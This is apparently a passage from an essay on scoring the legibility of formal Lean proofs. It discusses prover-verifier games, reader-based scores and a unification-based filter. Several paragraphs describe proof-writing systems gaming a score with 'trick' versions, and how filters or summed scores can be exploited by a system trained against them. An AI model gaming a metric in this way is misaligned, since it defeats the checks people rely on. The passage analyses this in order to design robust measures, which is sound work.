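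A model trained to be easy to check also solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer, a loss known as the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by dividing the work between a solver and a translator. The solver doesn't change during training, while the translator learns to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier can check. In theory, the game reaches equilibrium when the translations are both faithful to the original solutions and easy to check. In the experiments, legibility improved without reducing accuracy, but the researchers judged the improvement only qualitatively and left a proper human study for later. They also suspect that part of the original tax arose because the prover had no room to reason before writing its answer.

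Dividing the work makes just as much sense for a structural target. One system can look for any proof, however ugly, and another can then rewrite it to raise the score, while Lean checks that the new version still proves the theorem. ProofOptimizer and Proof-Refactor already work this way, starting from finished proofs.

Prover-verifier games don't transfer so easily to formal proofs. The verifier has to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and Lean already does that for a 13-million-line proof that nobody can follow. A reader-based target for such proofs needs a harder task. For example, one could give a small model two versions of a proof and see which helps it more in proving a related theorem. This would test something close to the skill de Regt and Dieks had in mind. It would also reward good ordering, helpful names and an early statement of the main idea, which people care about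 even though they don't change which statements follow from which.

The disadvantage of using a small language model is that it may retain far more definitions than any person, yet lose track of an argument that a person could follow. A proof tuned to help the model could therefore be badly suited to people, and the only way to find out is to ask people, which again requires a panel of mathematicians.

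### A filter, or one term among several

Unification is probably more useful for rejecting bad proofs than for selecting the best one. Suppose a system writes a million versions of a proof, and on average one version in a million gets a top score by some trick. If we keep only the highest-scoring version, there is about a 63% chance that we pick a trick version, because that is the chance that the million include at least one. If we instead keep the better-scoring half and choose among those in some other way, trick versions make up only about two in a million of what remains. Filtering gives up some of the benefit of the score, but it makes us much less likely to pick a trick version.

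The calculation assumes that tricks are rare. This is reasonable if the system writes versions without regard to the score, but not if it has been trained to pass the filter. The filter should therefore not be used in training, or its threshold should be low enough that ordinary good proofs pass easily and tricks bring little advantage.

Another option is to combine unification with a reader-based score, since the two fail in different ways. Familiar phrasing may wrongly raise the score from a model of a reader, but it has little effect on a count of bits in standardized Lean. An artificial but compact definition may improve the bit count but confuse the reader. High scores on both are less likely to be the result of gaming. Requiring a minimum on each is safer than adding them, because a sum lets a system offset a very low score on one by gaming the other.

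The practical argument against using unification at all is that simpler measures may provide most of the same benefit. Deleting unused lemmas, removing repetition and splitting up very long proofs all make a proof tidier, and none of them needs a theory of explanation. A unification score also requires fixing a corpus, how much each step counts and a standard vocabulary. That extra work is justified only if the score selects better proofs than the simpler measures do, and no published comparison seems to show that it does.

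Another objection is that the target may discourage new ideas. A new method usually starts with a single application, so it may add more bits than it saves, as Planck's assumption about energy probably did in 1900. A system that had to find highly unified proofs from the start would tend to avoid such methods. Applying the target only after the proof is complete removes most of this danger. But a rewriting system could still replace an unusual argument with a longer chain of standard ones, because the standard ones add no bits, and the unusual argument might have been the part mathematicians most wanted to see.
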